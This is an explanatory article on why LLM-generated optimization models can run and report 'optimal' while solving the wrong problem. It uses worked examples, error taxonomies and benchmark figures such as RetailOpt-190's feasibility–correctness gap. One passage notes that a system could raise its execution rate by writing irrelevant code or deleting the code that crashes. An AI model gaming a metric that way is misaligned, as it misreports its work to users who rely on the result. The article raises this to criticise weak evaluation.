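# Why a solver-feasible result does not show that an optimization model is correct

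## From a written decision problem to a solver's answer

Mathematical optimization is the search for the best choice among a set of permitted ones, such as the cheapest delivery route, the most profitable production plan or a staff roster with little overtime. Someone writes the decision as a set of formulas, called the optimization model, and a program called a solver searches for the values that score best. Writing the model takes training. *OptiMUS* (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell, 2024) cites a survey by Gurobi, the maker of a widely used solver, in which 81% of its commercial users held advanced degrees. Since about 2022, researchers have been using large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to turn an ordinary description of the problem into code that a solver can run. That code can run without errors and still solve a different problem from the one described.

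### What an optimization model contains

*Introduction to Linear Programming*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, gives a small but complete example. A family firm makes plastic beer mugs and champagne glasses. A case of mugs earns $25 and takes 20 pounds of resin, while a case of champagne glasses earns $20 and takes 12 pounds. The firm can get at most 1,800 pounds of resin a day, makes about 15 cases an hour of either product, and works eight hours a day. It must decide how much of each product to make.

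The decision variables are the quantities the firm chooses, here B cases of mugs and C cases of champagne glasses a day. The objective is the quantity it wants to maximize, or minimize if it is a cost. The constraints are the conditions any plan must meet.

```
maximize     25B + 20C
subject to   20B + 12C ≤ 1,800      (resin)
             B/15 + C/15 ≤ 8        (hours)
             B ≥ 0,  C ≥ 0
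```

The feasible set is all the pairs (B, C) that meet every constraint. On a graph it is a four-sided area with corners at (0, 0), (90, 0), (45, 75) and (0, 120). Because the objective is a weighted sum, one of the corners must be a best plan, and here it is 45 cases of mugs and 75 of champagne glasses, for a profit of $2,625. That plan uses up both the resin and the hours, so both constraints are binding, meaning that they limit the optimal answer. More resin or more hours would raise the profit.

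A model of this kind, with finitely many variables, a linear objective and linear equations or inequalities as constraints, is a linear program. Many decisions come in whole units, however. With 1,790 pounds of resin the best plan becomes 43.75 cases of mugs and 76.25 of champagne glasses, worth $2,618.75, and a firm that sells only full cases must settle for 43 and 77, worth $2,615. A mixed-integer linear program adds the requirement that some of the variables be integers. In general form it reads:

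```
minimize     Σj cj xj
subject to   Σj aij xj  (≤, = or ≥)  bi     for i = 1, …, m
             lj ≤ xj ≤ uj                   for j = 1, …, n
             xj integer                     for j in I
```

Here the x's are the variables, I lists those that must be whole numbers, and everything else is data. Integer variables restricted to 0 and 1 stand for yes-or-no choices. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a power company deciding which generating units to run in each of five hours. One 0–1 variable, u, records whether a unit is on, and another, y, records whether it has just started up, which costs money.

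The written description leaves out some constraints, so the modeler has to supply them. One is that a firm cannot make a negative number of mugs. Another, in the power example, is the inequality that forces y to equal 1 whenever a unit goes from off to on.

### Who does what along the way

When people do this work, a stakeholder first describes the problem in the terms of their trade. An expert in operations research, the field that studies such decisions, then extracts the variables, objective and constraints and writes them in a modeling language that solvers can interpret. Ramamonjison, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NL4Opt Competition*, call the process iterative and strenuous. According to the Washington slides, choosing the decision variables is the hardest part, and some modelers follow a decision-maker around for days, weeks or even months to find out what the person actually decides.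 A language model usually has to work from a few paragraphs of text instead.

An automated pipeline passes through the same objects: the description, the mathematical model, the solver code and the answer. Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoop*, ask a language model to cover the writing in a single response with four stages:

- *Understand*: list the direction of the objective, the variables, the constraints and the data.
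- *Formalize*: write the formulas, and decide for each variable whether it is continuous, integer or 0–1. The prompt suggests questions such as whether one can order 2.7 pallets.
- *Synthesize*: turn the formulas into Python code that calls Gurobi.
- *Verify*: compare the code with the description and correct any discrepancy.

OptiMUS instead divides the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. A formulator writes the mathematics, a programmer writes the code, an evaluator runs it, and a manager chooses which agent acts next. Despite its name, the evaluator only checks for errors that occur when the code runs.

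Mistakes can enter when translating the text into formulas or the formulas into code. *OptArgus* (2026), a system for finding such mistakes, has a separate agent for the second kind. In typical cases, the code maximizes a cost that the formulas minimize, or creates only some of the variables in a family that the formulas define.

Once the code is written, the solver works only on numbers and inequalities. *SAC-Opt* (2025) notes that solvers check syntax and feasibility but cannot determine whether the logic reflects the original intent. The code must then turn the solver's output into a usable answer. An expert may replace a model's quantities with prices because the resulting problem has the same optimal value and solves faster, but the solver then returns prices instead of quantities. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires valid code to recover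 the original decisions wherever the task asks for them. The cup firm, for example, needs the decisions, 45 and 75, as well as the optimal value, $2,625.

### What the solver reports

Along with any values it finds, a solver returns a status. The names vary a little between products, but four outcomes matter most.

Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* defines *optimal* to mean that the solver has solved the model to optimality within its numerical tolerances and that a solution is available. Google's *Enum Status* defines *feasible* to mean that the solver has found values that satisfy the constraints but are not necessarily the best, which often happens when time runs out. Gurobi has no separate status for this case. It reports the limit that stopped the search, and the user has to check what solution is available.

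*Infeasible* means that no values satisfy all the constraints at once. The cup model would be infeasible if the firm had also promised a customer 130 cases a day, because eight hours is enough time to make only 120. *Unbounded* means that the objective can improve without limit, as it would if the modeler forgot to include the limits on both resin and hours. In Gurobi, an unbounded status does not establish that the model has a feasible solution, and a separate status code means that the model is either infeasible or unbounded but the solver has not determined which.

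Each of these statuses describes the formulas in the code. An infeasible or unbounded status gives the reader some reason to suspect a mistake. AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell note that an unbounded result may point to an accidentally omitted constraint. An infeasible result is harder to interpret, because the model may contain a constraint that is too strict or the request may really be impossible. Lian and colleagues deliberately include some impossible requests in their test problems. An optimal status gives no such warning. If the modeler forgets only the eight-hour limit, the solver returns a plan for 150 cases of champagne glasses with a profit of $3,000 and reports "optimal", although the plan takes ten hours.

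### Five levels of success

People can mean quite different things when they say that a generated model "works".

1. **The code runs.** It executes without crashing. A program that ends by reporting "infeasible" has still reached this level.
2. **The solver finds a feasible answer.** It returns values that satisfy the constraints in the code, which makes the result solver-feasible. The share of test problems on which this happens is the execution rate.
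3. **The optimal value matches a reference.** Someone has already solved the problem and stored the answer, here $2,625, and the new model returns the same number within a tolerance. Such a value match is only available for problems with a known answer.
4. **The model is faithful to the text.** Its variables, constraints and objective express the described problem, in any equivalent form.
5. **The text states what the decision-maker needs.** The cup description puts no limit on how many champagne glasses customers will buy, so a faithful model has no such limit either.

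The step from the third level to the fourth is easy to overlook. Suppose the modeler leaves out B ≥ 0 and C ≥ 0. The solver still returns 45, 75 and $2,625 on the original data, so the value matches. But if the profit on mugs rises to $40, the same model becomes unbounded, because making a negative number of champagne glasses frees resin and hours for ever more mugs. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, start from the point that a word problem describes a family of instances, one for each set of numbers, and a faithful model has to be correct across the family. The levels are also not strictly cumulative, because a correct model can fail to match a reference value that is itself wrong, as Li and Hai point out.

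Faithfulness is hard to judge by eye, even for specialists. In the power example, the description requires the *selected* plants to have enough reserve to raise their output if demand exceeds the forecast. The constraint printed by Xiao and colleagues sums maximum output minus current output over all plants, including those that are switched off, so an idle plant's full capacity counts as reserve. Multiplying each plant's maximum output by its on–off variable u would fix the formula, but a solver would process either version.

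### Early systems and the failure they left open

The first large public test, the NL4Opt competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022, scored entries without a solver. The organizers prepared 1,101 short word problems, all of them linear programs, and compared each objective and constraint in an entry with the experts' version. The winning entry scored 0.899 out of 1. The organizers later tried ChatGPT, with experts checking its formulas by hand, and it scored 0.927. Its most common mistakes were wrong coefficients in constraints, followed by superfluous constraints and inequalities that pointed the wrong way. Scoring each formula separately somewhat overstates how well a system formulates whole problems. If each formula has a 92.7% chance of being right, independently of the others, a problem with four formulas comes out entirely right about 74% of the time. OptiMUS, a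 later system that used the language model GPT-4, also wrote and ran code. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues counted a problem as solved if the code ran and the optimal value was correct. On the NL4Opt problems, 85.6% of its programs ran and 78.8% solved the problem; on ComplexOR, a harder collection, the figures were 76.2% and 66.7%. The researchers warned that verification is especially difficult when code runs but its output is wrong. They also declined to rank systems by how often code crashed, since a system can avoid crashes by writing short, irrelevant code or by deleting the part that caused the error.

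Lian and colleagues formally defined this problem in 2026. They call code a *silent failure* if it executes without error and returns a solver-feasible solution but is not semantically correct. Code is semantically correct if the model captures every constraint and objective term in the description, so that its feasible set and objective match the intended ones. In terms of the levels above, a silent failure reaches the second but not the fourth. On the retail problems in their study, one language model had an execution rate of 91.1% but got 0.5% right. The requirement that feasible sets match needs some care because, as Li, Huang and colleagues observe, valid approaches to the same task may use different variables and different feasible sets. Faithfulness therefore has to allow for equivalent forms.

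Other papers classify failures differently. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SemOPT*, divide them into syntactic and semantic errors, and count both crashing code and infeasible models as syntactic. If a language model invents a 130-case requirement for the cup firm, the error is therefore "syntactic" because the solver exposes it, even though the Python is correct and the mistake is in the mathematics. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) instead classifies errors by how they change the feasible set. If the generated model is too restrictive, its answer is still allowed but may be worse than the true optimum, and if the model permits nothing, there is no solution.

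These choices affect the statistics. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, attributes 21–31% of failures to pure coding errors. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues reported the same range for OptiMUS in 2024 (21.0% to 30.8%, depending on the test set), so the survey's figure probably describes GPT-4 rather than the systems of 2026. *FrontierOR* (2026), which uses large-scale problems and sorts errors into five categories, found a different mix among newer language models. The largest category was errors in specifying constraints for Claude Opus 4.6 (39.1%) and implementation errors for Claude Fable 5 (32.0%). Both figures are shares of the errors each model made, so they don't measure how often either model was wrong.

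## How a wrong model still earns an "optimal" status

A solver works only on the numbers and inequalities in the code, so two problems with different descriptions get the same status if they produce the same numbers and inequalities. A wrong model can therefore get an "optimal" status just as a correct one can. Some wrong models are infeasible, however, and a small example shows which ones.

### A shop that buys milk

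A shop plans its milk purchases for two weeks. It must meet demand of 60 units in week 1 and 100 in week 2. It can buy at most 120 units a week, at 2 per unit in week 1 and 5 in week 2. Keeping a unit from week 1 to week 2 costs 1, but milk expires at the end of the week in which the shop buys it.

Let x1 and x2 be the purchases in the two weeks, and let s be the number of units that the shop buys in week 1 and keeps for week 2. The faithful model is:

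```
minimize     2·x1 + 5·x2 + 1·s
subject to   x1 − s ≥ 60              (week 1 demand)
             x2 + s ≥ 100             (week 2 demand)
             x1 ≤ 120,  x2 ≤ 120      (purchase limits)
             s = 0                    (expiry)
             x1, x2, s ≥ 0
```

Because s is zero, the shop has to buy at least 60 units in week 1 and at least 100 in week 2. Buying more only adds cost, so the optimum is 2 × 60 + 5 × 100 = 620.

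Suppose a language model writes everything except the expiry line. Milk for week 2 can then be bought in week 1 and stored, at 2 + 1 = 3 per unit instead of 5. The limit of 120 in week 1 leaves room for 60 such units after meeting that week's demand. The solver returns a plan with the status "optimal" that buys 120 units in week 1, stores 60 of them, and buys 40 in week 2, for a total cost of 240 + 60 + 200 = 500.

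In the shop, the 60 extra units spoil at the end of week 1. The shop has only 40 units on order for week 2, when customers want 100, so it is 60 short. If someone notices in time, the shop can still buy the missing 60 at the week 2 price without exceeding the purchase limit. It will then have spent 240 + 500 = 740 on milk alone, 120 more than the faithful plan would have cost.

The model without the expiry line would be correct for a shop that sold long-life milk and had no expiry rule, and 500 would be the right answer there. The solver receives the same numbers in both cases, so nothing it computes can show which kind of milk the shop sells. The only way to find out is to compare the model with the description.

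### What each kind of error does to the feasible set

Let F be the set of plans that satisfy the faithful model, and G the set that satisfy the generated model. If the generated model leaves out a constraint and is otherwise right, every plan in F still meets the remaining constraints, so F lies inside G. Omitting a constraint can therefore never make a feasible problem infeasible. Because the cheapest plan in F is also in G, the minimum cost over G is no higher than the minimum over F. Likewise, if the objective is profit, the maximum over G is no lower. The reported optimum therefore looks at least as good as the true one. The solver's status reveals the omission only if the objective has no limit over G, in which case the status is "unbounded".

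The solver returns the cheapest plan in G, and plans that break the missing rule are often cheap because they break it. For example, selling expired milk lowers the calculated cost. The damage is therefore also worse than if the solver picked a plan from G at random.

An added or tightened constraint has the opposite effect. G now lies inside F, so the solver's plan is still permitted, but the reported optimum is the same as the true one or worse. If G is empty, the solver returns "infeasible", which exposes the error. In the milk example, suppose instead that the shop sells long-life milk but the generated model includes an expiry rule. The solver reports 620, and the plan works, but the shop pays 120 more than it needs to.

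When an inequality points the wrong way or a number is in the wrong place, the wrong model's feasible set generally neither contains the correct model's nor lies inside it, so the optimal value can rise or fall. The table shows the effect of eight errors, each made separately, on the model for fresh milk, whose correct cost is 620.

| Error in the milk model | Feasible set | Solver's result | What happens in the shop |
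|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry rule missing | Larger | Optimal, 500 | 60 units spoil and week 2 is 60 short |
| Week 2 demand missing | Larger | Optimal, 120 | Week 2 is 100 short |
| Purchase limits missing | Larger | Optimal, 620 | Demand met at the right cost |
| One limit of 120 for both weeks together | Smaller, in fact empty | Infeasible | No plan |
| Purchase limits reversed (at least 120 a week) | Almost entirely different | Optimal, 840 | Demand met, 80 units wasted |
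| Demands reversed (at most 60 and 100) | Almost entirely different | Optimal, 0 | The shop buys nothing |
| Demands of the two weeks swapped | Partly different | Optimal, 500 | 40 units spoil and week 2 is 40 short |
| Prices of the two weeks swapped | Unchanged | Optimal, 500 | Demand met, but the bill is 620 |

The solver returns "optimal" for seven of the eight faulty models, and in five of those the optimal cost is below the true minimum. The optimal value doesn't identify the mistake, since three unrelated errors all give 500. An error confined to the objective, such as the swapped prices, doesn't change the feasible set, so a model with only that kind of error is feasible whenever the faithful model is.

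The missing purchase limits do not affect the result with these numbers because they are not binding. If week 2 customers wanted 130 units, the shop could not buy that many and the faithful model would be infeasible, but the model without limits would return an "optimal" plan costing 770. In practice, too, a wrong model can reach the right optimal value. Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, report that a language model did so on an aircraft-assignment problem with only two of the four reference constraints. They also point out that a check that only distinguishes feasible from infeasible can miss wrong coefficients, wrong signs and misplaced terms inside a constraint. The swapped demands in the table are an example of such an error.

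### When "infeasible" is the right answer

A faithful model can be infeasible. Suppose deliveries take a week, milk keeps only for the week in which it arrives, and the shop starts with no stock. Anything the shop orders in week 1 arrives in week 2, so it has nothing to sell to the first 60 customers. The first constraint becomes 0 − s ≥ 60, which no permitted value of s can satisfy. "Infeasible" is then the correct answer, and it is useful because the shop learns that it has promised something it cannot deliver.

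A model that ignores the delivery time would hide this, because it returns the earlier plan and reports a cost of 620. Another wrong model might include the delivery time but not set the opening stock to zero. The solver can then choose an opening stock of 60 units at no cost, order 100 units in week 1 at a price of 2, and report an optimal cost of 200. The execution rate counts both programs as successes and the correct one as a failure.

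Whether "infeasible" is right depends on what the description allows. If the shop may turn customers away at a penalty of 10 per unit, the faithful model needs a variable for unmet demand in each week. Its optimum is 800, made up of 600 in penalties for week 1 and 200 for the milk that arrives in week 2. A model without these variables is infeasible. The rule that omissions enlarge the feasible set applies to constraints, not variables. Leaving out a variable has the same effect as fixing it at zero, which is an extra constraint, so the set shrinks.

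Lian and colleagues use this in RetailOpt-190, their collection of 190 retail inventory problems. In one group of problems they multiply all demand by five, far beyond what the suppliers can produce, and in another they cut storage space to a tenth. The reference model remains feasible, though at a very high cost, because it treats unmet demand as lost sales. On these problems, an "infeasible" status from the generated code suggests a structural mistake, such as missing variables for lost sales. In the milk problem, the same status is correct for one version and a sign of error for the other, so it has to be checked against the problem description.

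### Where the errors enter

The feasible-set argument predicts how an error will affect the status, but not how often language models make each kind of error. *OptArgus* offers the most detailed classification for counting these errors. It requires that the mathematical model express the meaning of the description and that the code carry out the mathematical model. If a description requires exactly two trucks and the formulas allow at most two, the first condition fails. If the formulas contain a limit for every warehouse and the code never creates those limits, the second fails. A mistake that the code copies from the formulas is counted once, as an error in the formulas.

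Requiring both conditions is slightly stricter than necessary for someone who only wants the answer. When the formula is wrong, the code can depart from it and happen to be right. The output as a whole then fails the test, even though the solver receives a faithful model.

The classification divides errors into 83 types in four families. The first three families cover the step from text to formulas, and the fourth covers the step from formulas to code. To see how often each family occurs, the researchers gave 484 problems to 13 language models, and experts in operations research examined all 6,292 outputs.

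| Family | Types of error | Outputs with such an error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 18 | 92 | Minimizing total distance when the longest route matters |
| Variable | 18 | 1,126 | Allowing 2.4 truck trips |
| Constraint | 31 | 571 | Matching total supply to total demand instead of serving each customer |
| Implementation | 16 | 675 | Creating a capacity limit for one period instead of every period |

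In the example for the objective family, a refrigerated transport carrier wants to keep its longest route short so that no load spends too long on the road. Suppose one plan has routes of 10 and 2 hours and another has two routes of 7 hours. The second plan is better for the carrier, but a model that minimizes total route time chooses the first, because its total is 12 hours rather than 14. The correct model, which minimizes the longest route, has the same feasible set.

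Other errors in the objective family change which plans are feasible. A chemical plant may require that the stock in a tank never fall below a safety level. If the generated model replaces this rule with a penalty in the objective, plans that break the rule become feasible, and the solver will choose one whenever it has a better objective value, penalty included, than every plan that follows the rule. Conversely, a generated model can turn a request to balance work between production lines as far as possible into a constraint that all lines carry exactly the same load, which may leave no feasible plan.

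The most familiar mistake with variables is to let a quantity that comes in whole units take fractional values. Lian and colleagues describe this as a common failure of language models, which default to continuous variables. If a truck carries 10 tons and each trip costs 500, moving 24 tons takes three trips and costs 1,500, but a model with a continuous variable reports 2.4 trips and a cost of 1,200. Dropping the whole-number requirement enlarges the feasible set, as other omissions do, so the cost looks better. The opposite mistake is to require whole kilograms of an ingredient that a factory can weigh to the gram, which can only shrink the set. A third mistake is to treat a calculated quantity as a free choice. If the model doesn't calculate the stock at the end of a week from the previous stock, purchases and sales, its solution can include goods that nobody bought.

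The constraint family is the largest. Applied to the milk shop, the example in the table replaces the two weekly demands with a single requirement that purchases over both weeks reach 160. Any plan that meets each demand also meets their sum, so the set of feasible plans can only grow. The solver returns a plan that buys 120 units at the cheap price and 40 at the expensive one, and reports an optimal cost of 440. The same thing happens when a model checks only the total length of a maintenance job that must run without interruption, because the model then accepts work done on scattered days.

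In scheduling, a single wrong symbol can make a constraint too loose for some pairs of tasks in a project and too strict for others. If task j may start only when task i has finished, its start time must be at least the start time of i plus the duration of i. OptArgus lists the error of adding the duration of j instead. With a five-day task followed by a two-day task, the wrong formula lets the second task begin three days too early. If the durations are swapped, it delays the second task by three days unnecessarily.

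An implementation error may not appear in the mathematical formulation. For example, a programmer or language model may write a capacity limit for every facility in every period, but then code a loop over only the facilities. The formulas are correct, but the solver works on a problem with most of its limits missing. Other errors remove valid options. A filter that removes zero-cost transport links because they look like data errors may delete the best routes. Errors can also occur after the solver has finished, when the program reads the wrong variable or reports the result of an earlier run. In those cases the model and the status are correct, but the user still gets the wrong answer.

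An output can have errors from more than one family, so the 2,464 labels cover at most 2,084 faulty outputs. One small language model, Qwen3-4b, produced 397 of the 675 implementation errors. Without it, the totals are 79 for objectives, 1,032 for variables, 531 for constraints and 278 for implementation, which makes constraint errors almost twice as common as implementation errors. Variable errors are the most common with or without Qwen3-4b. The experts recorded only the family of each error, so the counts do not distinguish missing whole-number requirements from other variable errors. Some variable errors, such as unnecessary extra variables, mostly make the optimization model larger and slower to solve and do not necessarily make it unfaithful.

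The researchers also left out stronger systems such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because they would have made too few mistakes on the 484 problems to study, so the counts describe how weaker models fail on fairly easy tasks.

### Typical mistakes with stock and time

Inventory problems give a closer view of how small these mistakes can be. In RetailOpt-190, a retailer typically orders several perishable products for several locations over 20 weeks. The reference model sorts stock by remaining life. A product with a shelf life of ten weeks enters the top group, number 10, moves down one group each week if nobody buys it, and expires at the end of its week in group 1. Lian and colleagues list several ways in which generated models depart from this scheme:

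- *Reversed aging.* The stock moves up the groups instead of down. If deliveries still enter at the top, unsold goods have no next group to move to and are gone after one week. If deliveries enter at the bottom, the goods never expire.
- *Unexplained opening stock.* The model sets the opening stock of fresh goods correctly but forgets to set the older groups to zero. The solver then fills them at no cost, and the total cost falls to about zero.
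- *Holding cost on expiring goods.* Units in group 1 either sell or expire, so nobody stores them for another week. If the model charges for storing them anyway, an expired unit of the basic product costs 3 (1 for storage and 2 for waste) instead of 2.
- *Sales counted twice.* The model subtracts sales when it records new deliveries, and again when it moves the remaining stock to the next group.
- *Reversed substitution.* The retailer may give a customer the premium product when the basic one has run out. The generated model lets the basic product replace the premium one instead.
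- *Demand shifted by a week.* The model numbers the weeks from 1, while Python numbers the entries of a list from 0. Code that looks up entry 1 for week 1 gets the demand for week 2.

Most of these errors leave the program feasible. The opening stock error most clearly enlarges the feasible set, and the resulting cost of about zero should raise suspicion even though the status is "optimal". The holding cost error changes only the objective. Reversed aging can have either of two opposite effects, depending on a choice made elsewhere in the model, and reversed substitution permits some exchanges while forbidding others. In plain Python, the shift in demand would crash the program at the last week, because a list of 20 weeks has no entry numbered 20. The error goes unnoticed only if the loop stops early or the code supplies a value for the missing entry.

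Lian and colleagues give a frequency for only one error on the list. In pilot experiments with four leading language models, about 35% of attempts reversed the direction of substitution. They describe the other errors only as ones that language models make frequently or that the reference model guards against.

The printed sample prompt also gives the aging equation and states that storage costs start with group 2. If a program written from that prompt gets either rule wrong, the language model has failed to copy a stated rule, which is a different weakness from failing to derive one from a business description. This suggests that stating the rule will not always be enough.

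### The right structure with the wrong numbers

Copying errors become more likely as the amount of data grows. *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes modeling, which means choosing the right variables, objective and constraints, from binding, which means attaching each number in the description to the right place in that structure. A transport problem with 500 warehouses has the same formulas as one with five, so the modeling is no harder, but the binding is harder because there are more numbers to misplace.

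One of their problems concerns a chemical plant. Each batch of a catalyst earns 7.12, takes 1.85 hours in a reactor and 5.99 hours on a packaging line, and the plant can make from 0 to 6 whole batches. The reactor is available for 69.83 hours and the packaging line for 20.61. The problem describes other products in the same way. To get the structure right, a language model has to represent "whole-batch only" with an integer variable and write a constraint for each of the two shared resources. To get the binding right, it has to put every number, including those for the other products, in its proper place.

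Suppose the plant makes only the catalyst. Packaging allows three batches, which earn 21.36. If the generated code swaps the two time limits, all six batches fit, and the solver reports an optimal profit of 42.72, even though the plan needs almost 36 hours on a packaging line that is available for less than 21. In any problem where every product uses up limited resources and the plant may make nothing, a solver with time to finish still reports "optimal" if the code misreads one positive number as another. Making nothing satisfies every limit whatever the positive numbers are, so the model is always feasible, and the limited resources keep the profit finite.

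To measure how often binding fails, Gao and colleagues built Text2Opt-Bench, a set of test problems in 12 categories. They generated the data and solved each problem before having a language model write the description, so every problem was feasible and had a known answer. A generated program counted as correct if it ran, reached an optimal status and matched the known value to within one part in 10,000. For each capable model, between 60.4% and 92.3% of the failures on 1,012 resource-allocation problems like the one above had the right number of variables and constraints but the wrong optimal value. In the Qwen2.5 family, nearly all of the smallest model's failures were errors of structure, while 86% of the 32-billion-parameter model's failures were, by this measure, errors of binding.

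That measure probably overstates the share of binding errors. Reversing a constraint or making an integer variable continuous also leaves the number of variables and constraints unchanged. By the same test, several of the faulty milk models would count as binding errors, including the one whose solution is to buy nothing.

A second experiment avoids this difficulty by keeping the structure fixed and changing only the amount of data. Gao and colleagues used 50 small and 50 large problems in each of three categories. The large ones had 23,000 to 35,000 tokens, the fragments of words and numbers that language models process.

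| Accuracy, small problems → large problems | GPT-5 | GPT-5-Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 100% → 90% | 100% → 32% |
| Transportation with several objectives | 70% → 48% | 60% → 0% |
| Queues and staffing | 80% → 66% | 56% → 0% |

The transportation row is the most informative. Both models solved every small problem, so they could produce the formulation, and the larger problems only added more numbers. The other two rows are harder to interpret because the models already made mistakes on the small versions. Numbers in running text are even harder for models to handle than the tables used here. *OR-LLM-Bench*, by Gao, Ge and colleagues, describes a task in a related pipeline on which GPT-5 nano's performance fell by more than half beyond about 2,000 tokens. Both GPT-5 models date from 2025, and newer ones may well handle more data before their accuracy drops.

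Gao and colleagues also tested this explanation by putting the correct numbers in a separate file and having the language model write code that reads them from there, so that it no longer had to copy them from the prompt. In the categories where binding had been the main problem, accuracy rose by 12 to 27 percentage points for every model in the comparison. The code can still match an entry to the wrong constraint. The researchers also supplied the file from their own records, whereas a company that starts with a written description would first have to extract the numbers correctly.

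## How large the gap is when measured

Most modeling errors leave a program feasible, so a language model can return a feasible answer to nearly every problem and still get few of them right. The feasibility–correctness gap is the percentage of problems with a feasible answer minus the percentage with a correct one. In February 2026, Lian and colleagues reported a gap of about 90 percentage points on RetailOpt-190, their collection of retail inventory problems. How well that result generalizes to other problems depends on how they built the collection and scored the answers.

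### How RetailOpt-190 works

All 190 problems are based on one scenario, in which a retailer plans 20 weeks of orders for three perishable products at five distribution centers. Demand for the basic product rises from about 300 units a week to 1,300 in mid-season, but suppliers can deliver only 800. The retailer therefore has to build up stock beforehand without letting too much expire. Losing a sale costs 40 to 80 per unit, while throwing a unit away costs 2 or 3.

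Lian and colleagues defined 38 versions of this scenario in eight families. Some change only the data, for example by stopping production in the weeks of peak demand. Others add rules, such as a minimum order of 300 units, transfers between distribution centers, or customers who return part of what they bought. Each version comes in five variants, one with the original numbers and four in which demand and storage capacity vary at random by up to 15%. The five variants share the same formulas, so a language model that gets a rule wrong is likely to fail on all of them. The 190 results are therefore not fully independent.

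The language model receives the business description and all the data, about 2,900 tokens on average, and has one attempt to write a complete program. The researchers ran each program for up to 60 seconds and compared the outcome with that of their reference model. An answer counts as correct if it and the reference are both infeasible, or if both are feasible and their optimal values differ by less than 0.01%. The tolerance is 1% for problems with minimum orders, fixed order costs and similar discrete rules, because the solver may not reach the exact optimum in time. A second, looser score applies the 1% tolerance to all problems.

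### Feasible answers and correct answers

The table gives the strict scores for the study's two strongest language models. With direct generation, the language model writes the program straight away. With the structured prompt, it works through the four stages of ReLoop.

| Language model and prompt | Feasible | Correct | Gap, in points | Share of feasible answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
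| DeepSeek-V3.2, direct | 91.1% | 0.5% | 90.6 | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, structured | 53.2% | 3.7% | 49.5 | 6.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, direct | 72.1% | 22.6% | 49.5 | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, structured | 93.7% | 31.1% | 62.6 | 33.1% |

Someone choosing between the models by execution rate would pick the less accurate one. With direct generation, DeepSeek returned 173 feasible answers but got only one problem right, while Claude returned 137 and got 43 right.

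The last column matters most to a user who has a feasible answer and no reference value to compare it with. For Claude, fewer than one in three such answers were correct. These shares could be too high, because the scoring rule also counts a correct report of "infeasible" as a correct answer. If ten of Claude's 43 correct answers had been such reports, only 33 of its 137 feasible answers would have been right, or 24%. The correction could be substantial on a test set with many infeasible problems, but it is probably zero on RetailOpt-190. The reference model there stays feasible even in the family of extreme problems, and neither language model got any problem in that family right.

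Structured prompting lowered DeepSeek's execution rate by 38 points but raised its number of correct answers from one to seven. The execution rate fell because DeepSeek wrote out the mathematics as the prompt required and then often failed to turn it into valid Gurobi code. A developer who tuned the prompt to raise the execution rate would have rejected the version that produced more correct answers.

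The structured prompt improved both of Claude's rates, but it added 41 feasible answers and only 16 correct ones, so the gap widened from 49.5 to 62.6 points. A gap can also be small because a model returns few feasible answers. Lian and colleagues tested three 32-billion-parameter models, two of them trained specifically for optimization. With direct generation, two of the three returned no feasible answers and the third returned five, all incorrect, so the largest gap was 2.6 points. According to the researchers, such models typically simplify the task to a single week or a single product.

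Small models often fail to produce working code on easier problems too. *MiniOpt* (2026) reports average execution rates across eight test sets of 16.6% for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 41.9% for the 7-billion and 60.6% for the 14-billion. These rates count any program that runs without errors, whether or not it finds a feasible answer. They also vary a good deal between studies. On the complex problems in a test set called MAMO, *MiniOpt* reports that 63.3% of DeepSeek-V3's programs ran, while *OptiTree* (2025) reports 94.5% for the same model with a standard prompt. Differences in prompts and software probably explain most of that gap, so an execution rate reflects the whole setup as well as the language model.

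### Why harder problems widen the gap

Lian and colleagues also tested their models on 203 of the MAMO problems, which have shorter descriptions (about 459 tokens on average) and constraints that interact less. With direct generation, 94.1% of Claude's answers were feasible and 70.4% were correct, a gap of 23.7 points. About three in four of its feasible answers were correct, compared with fewer than one in three on the retail problems. DeepSeek's rates were 93.6% and 60.1%, although the second figure comes from an earlier paper and may refer to a different run. Lenient scoring does not explain the better results, because the tolerance was one part in a million, stricter than on the retail problems. Some of the remaining gap may come from errors in the test set, which *Large Language Models as Optimizers* lists among those with at least 20% of their stored answers wrong.

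A retail problem can combine more than 20 interacting constraints, and one mistake is enough to make the answer wrong. If a language model gets each constraint right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will correctly formulate 77% of problems with five constraints but only 36% of problems with 20. The execution rate need not fall as much, since leaving out a constraint cannot make a feasible problem infeasible.

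Mistakes are also easier to detect when many constraints bind. In the milk example, leaving out the purchase limits did not change the optimal cost, so the faulty model would have passed a comparison of optimal values. If every constraint affects the optimum, such an omission changes the optimal value and the answer is marked wrong. RetailOpt-190 may therefore expose errors that MAMO misses, which would explain part of the difference between the two test sets.

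Claude's direct results by family show how uneven the difficulty is:

| Family | Example of a change to the scenario | Claude's correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Core operations | Storing a unit costs 20 times as much | 11 of 20 |
| Assortment and substitution | Products can replace one another in a circle | 15 of 30 |
| Resource limits | Storage falls to 30% of its original size | 0 of 20 |
| Changing demand and supply | Production stops in the peak weeks | 1 of 30 |
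| Feasibility stress | Almost no storage anywhere | 0 of 20 |
| Discrete logistics | Orders come in packs of 100 | 0 of 20 |
| Networks | One large hub supplies four small sites | 6 of 30 |
| Multi-channel retail | Customers return up to 20% of purchases | 10 of 20 |

The researchers designed the first four families to have limited interaction between rules and the last four to have more. Claude got more of the first group right, 27 of 100 problems against 16 of 90, but the differences within each group are much larger than the difference between the groups.

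The most surprising result is in the fourth family, whose problems differ from the core problems only in their data. A single reference model solves all 190, so a program that is right for the core problems needs no new formulas here. Claude's score nevertheless fell from 55% to 3%. This may be because some of the core programs were wrong in ways that did not matter on the core data. For instance, a mistake in the substitution rule has little effect on the cost when stock covers most of the peak, but it changes the optimum when production stops for several weeks and the retailer needs substitutes.

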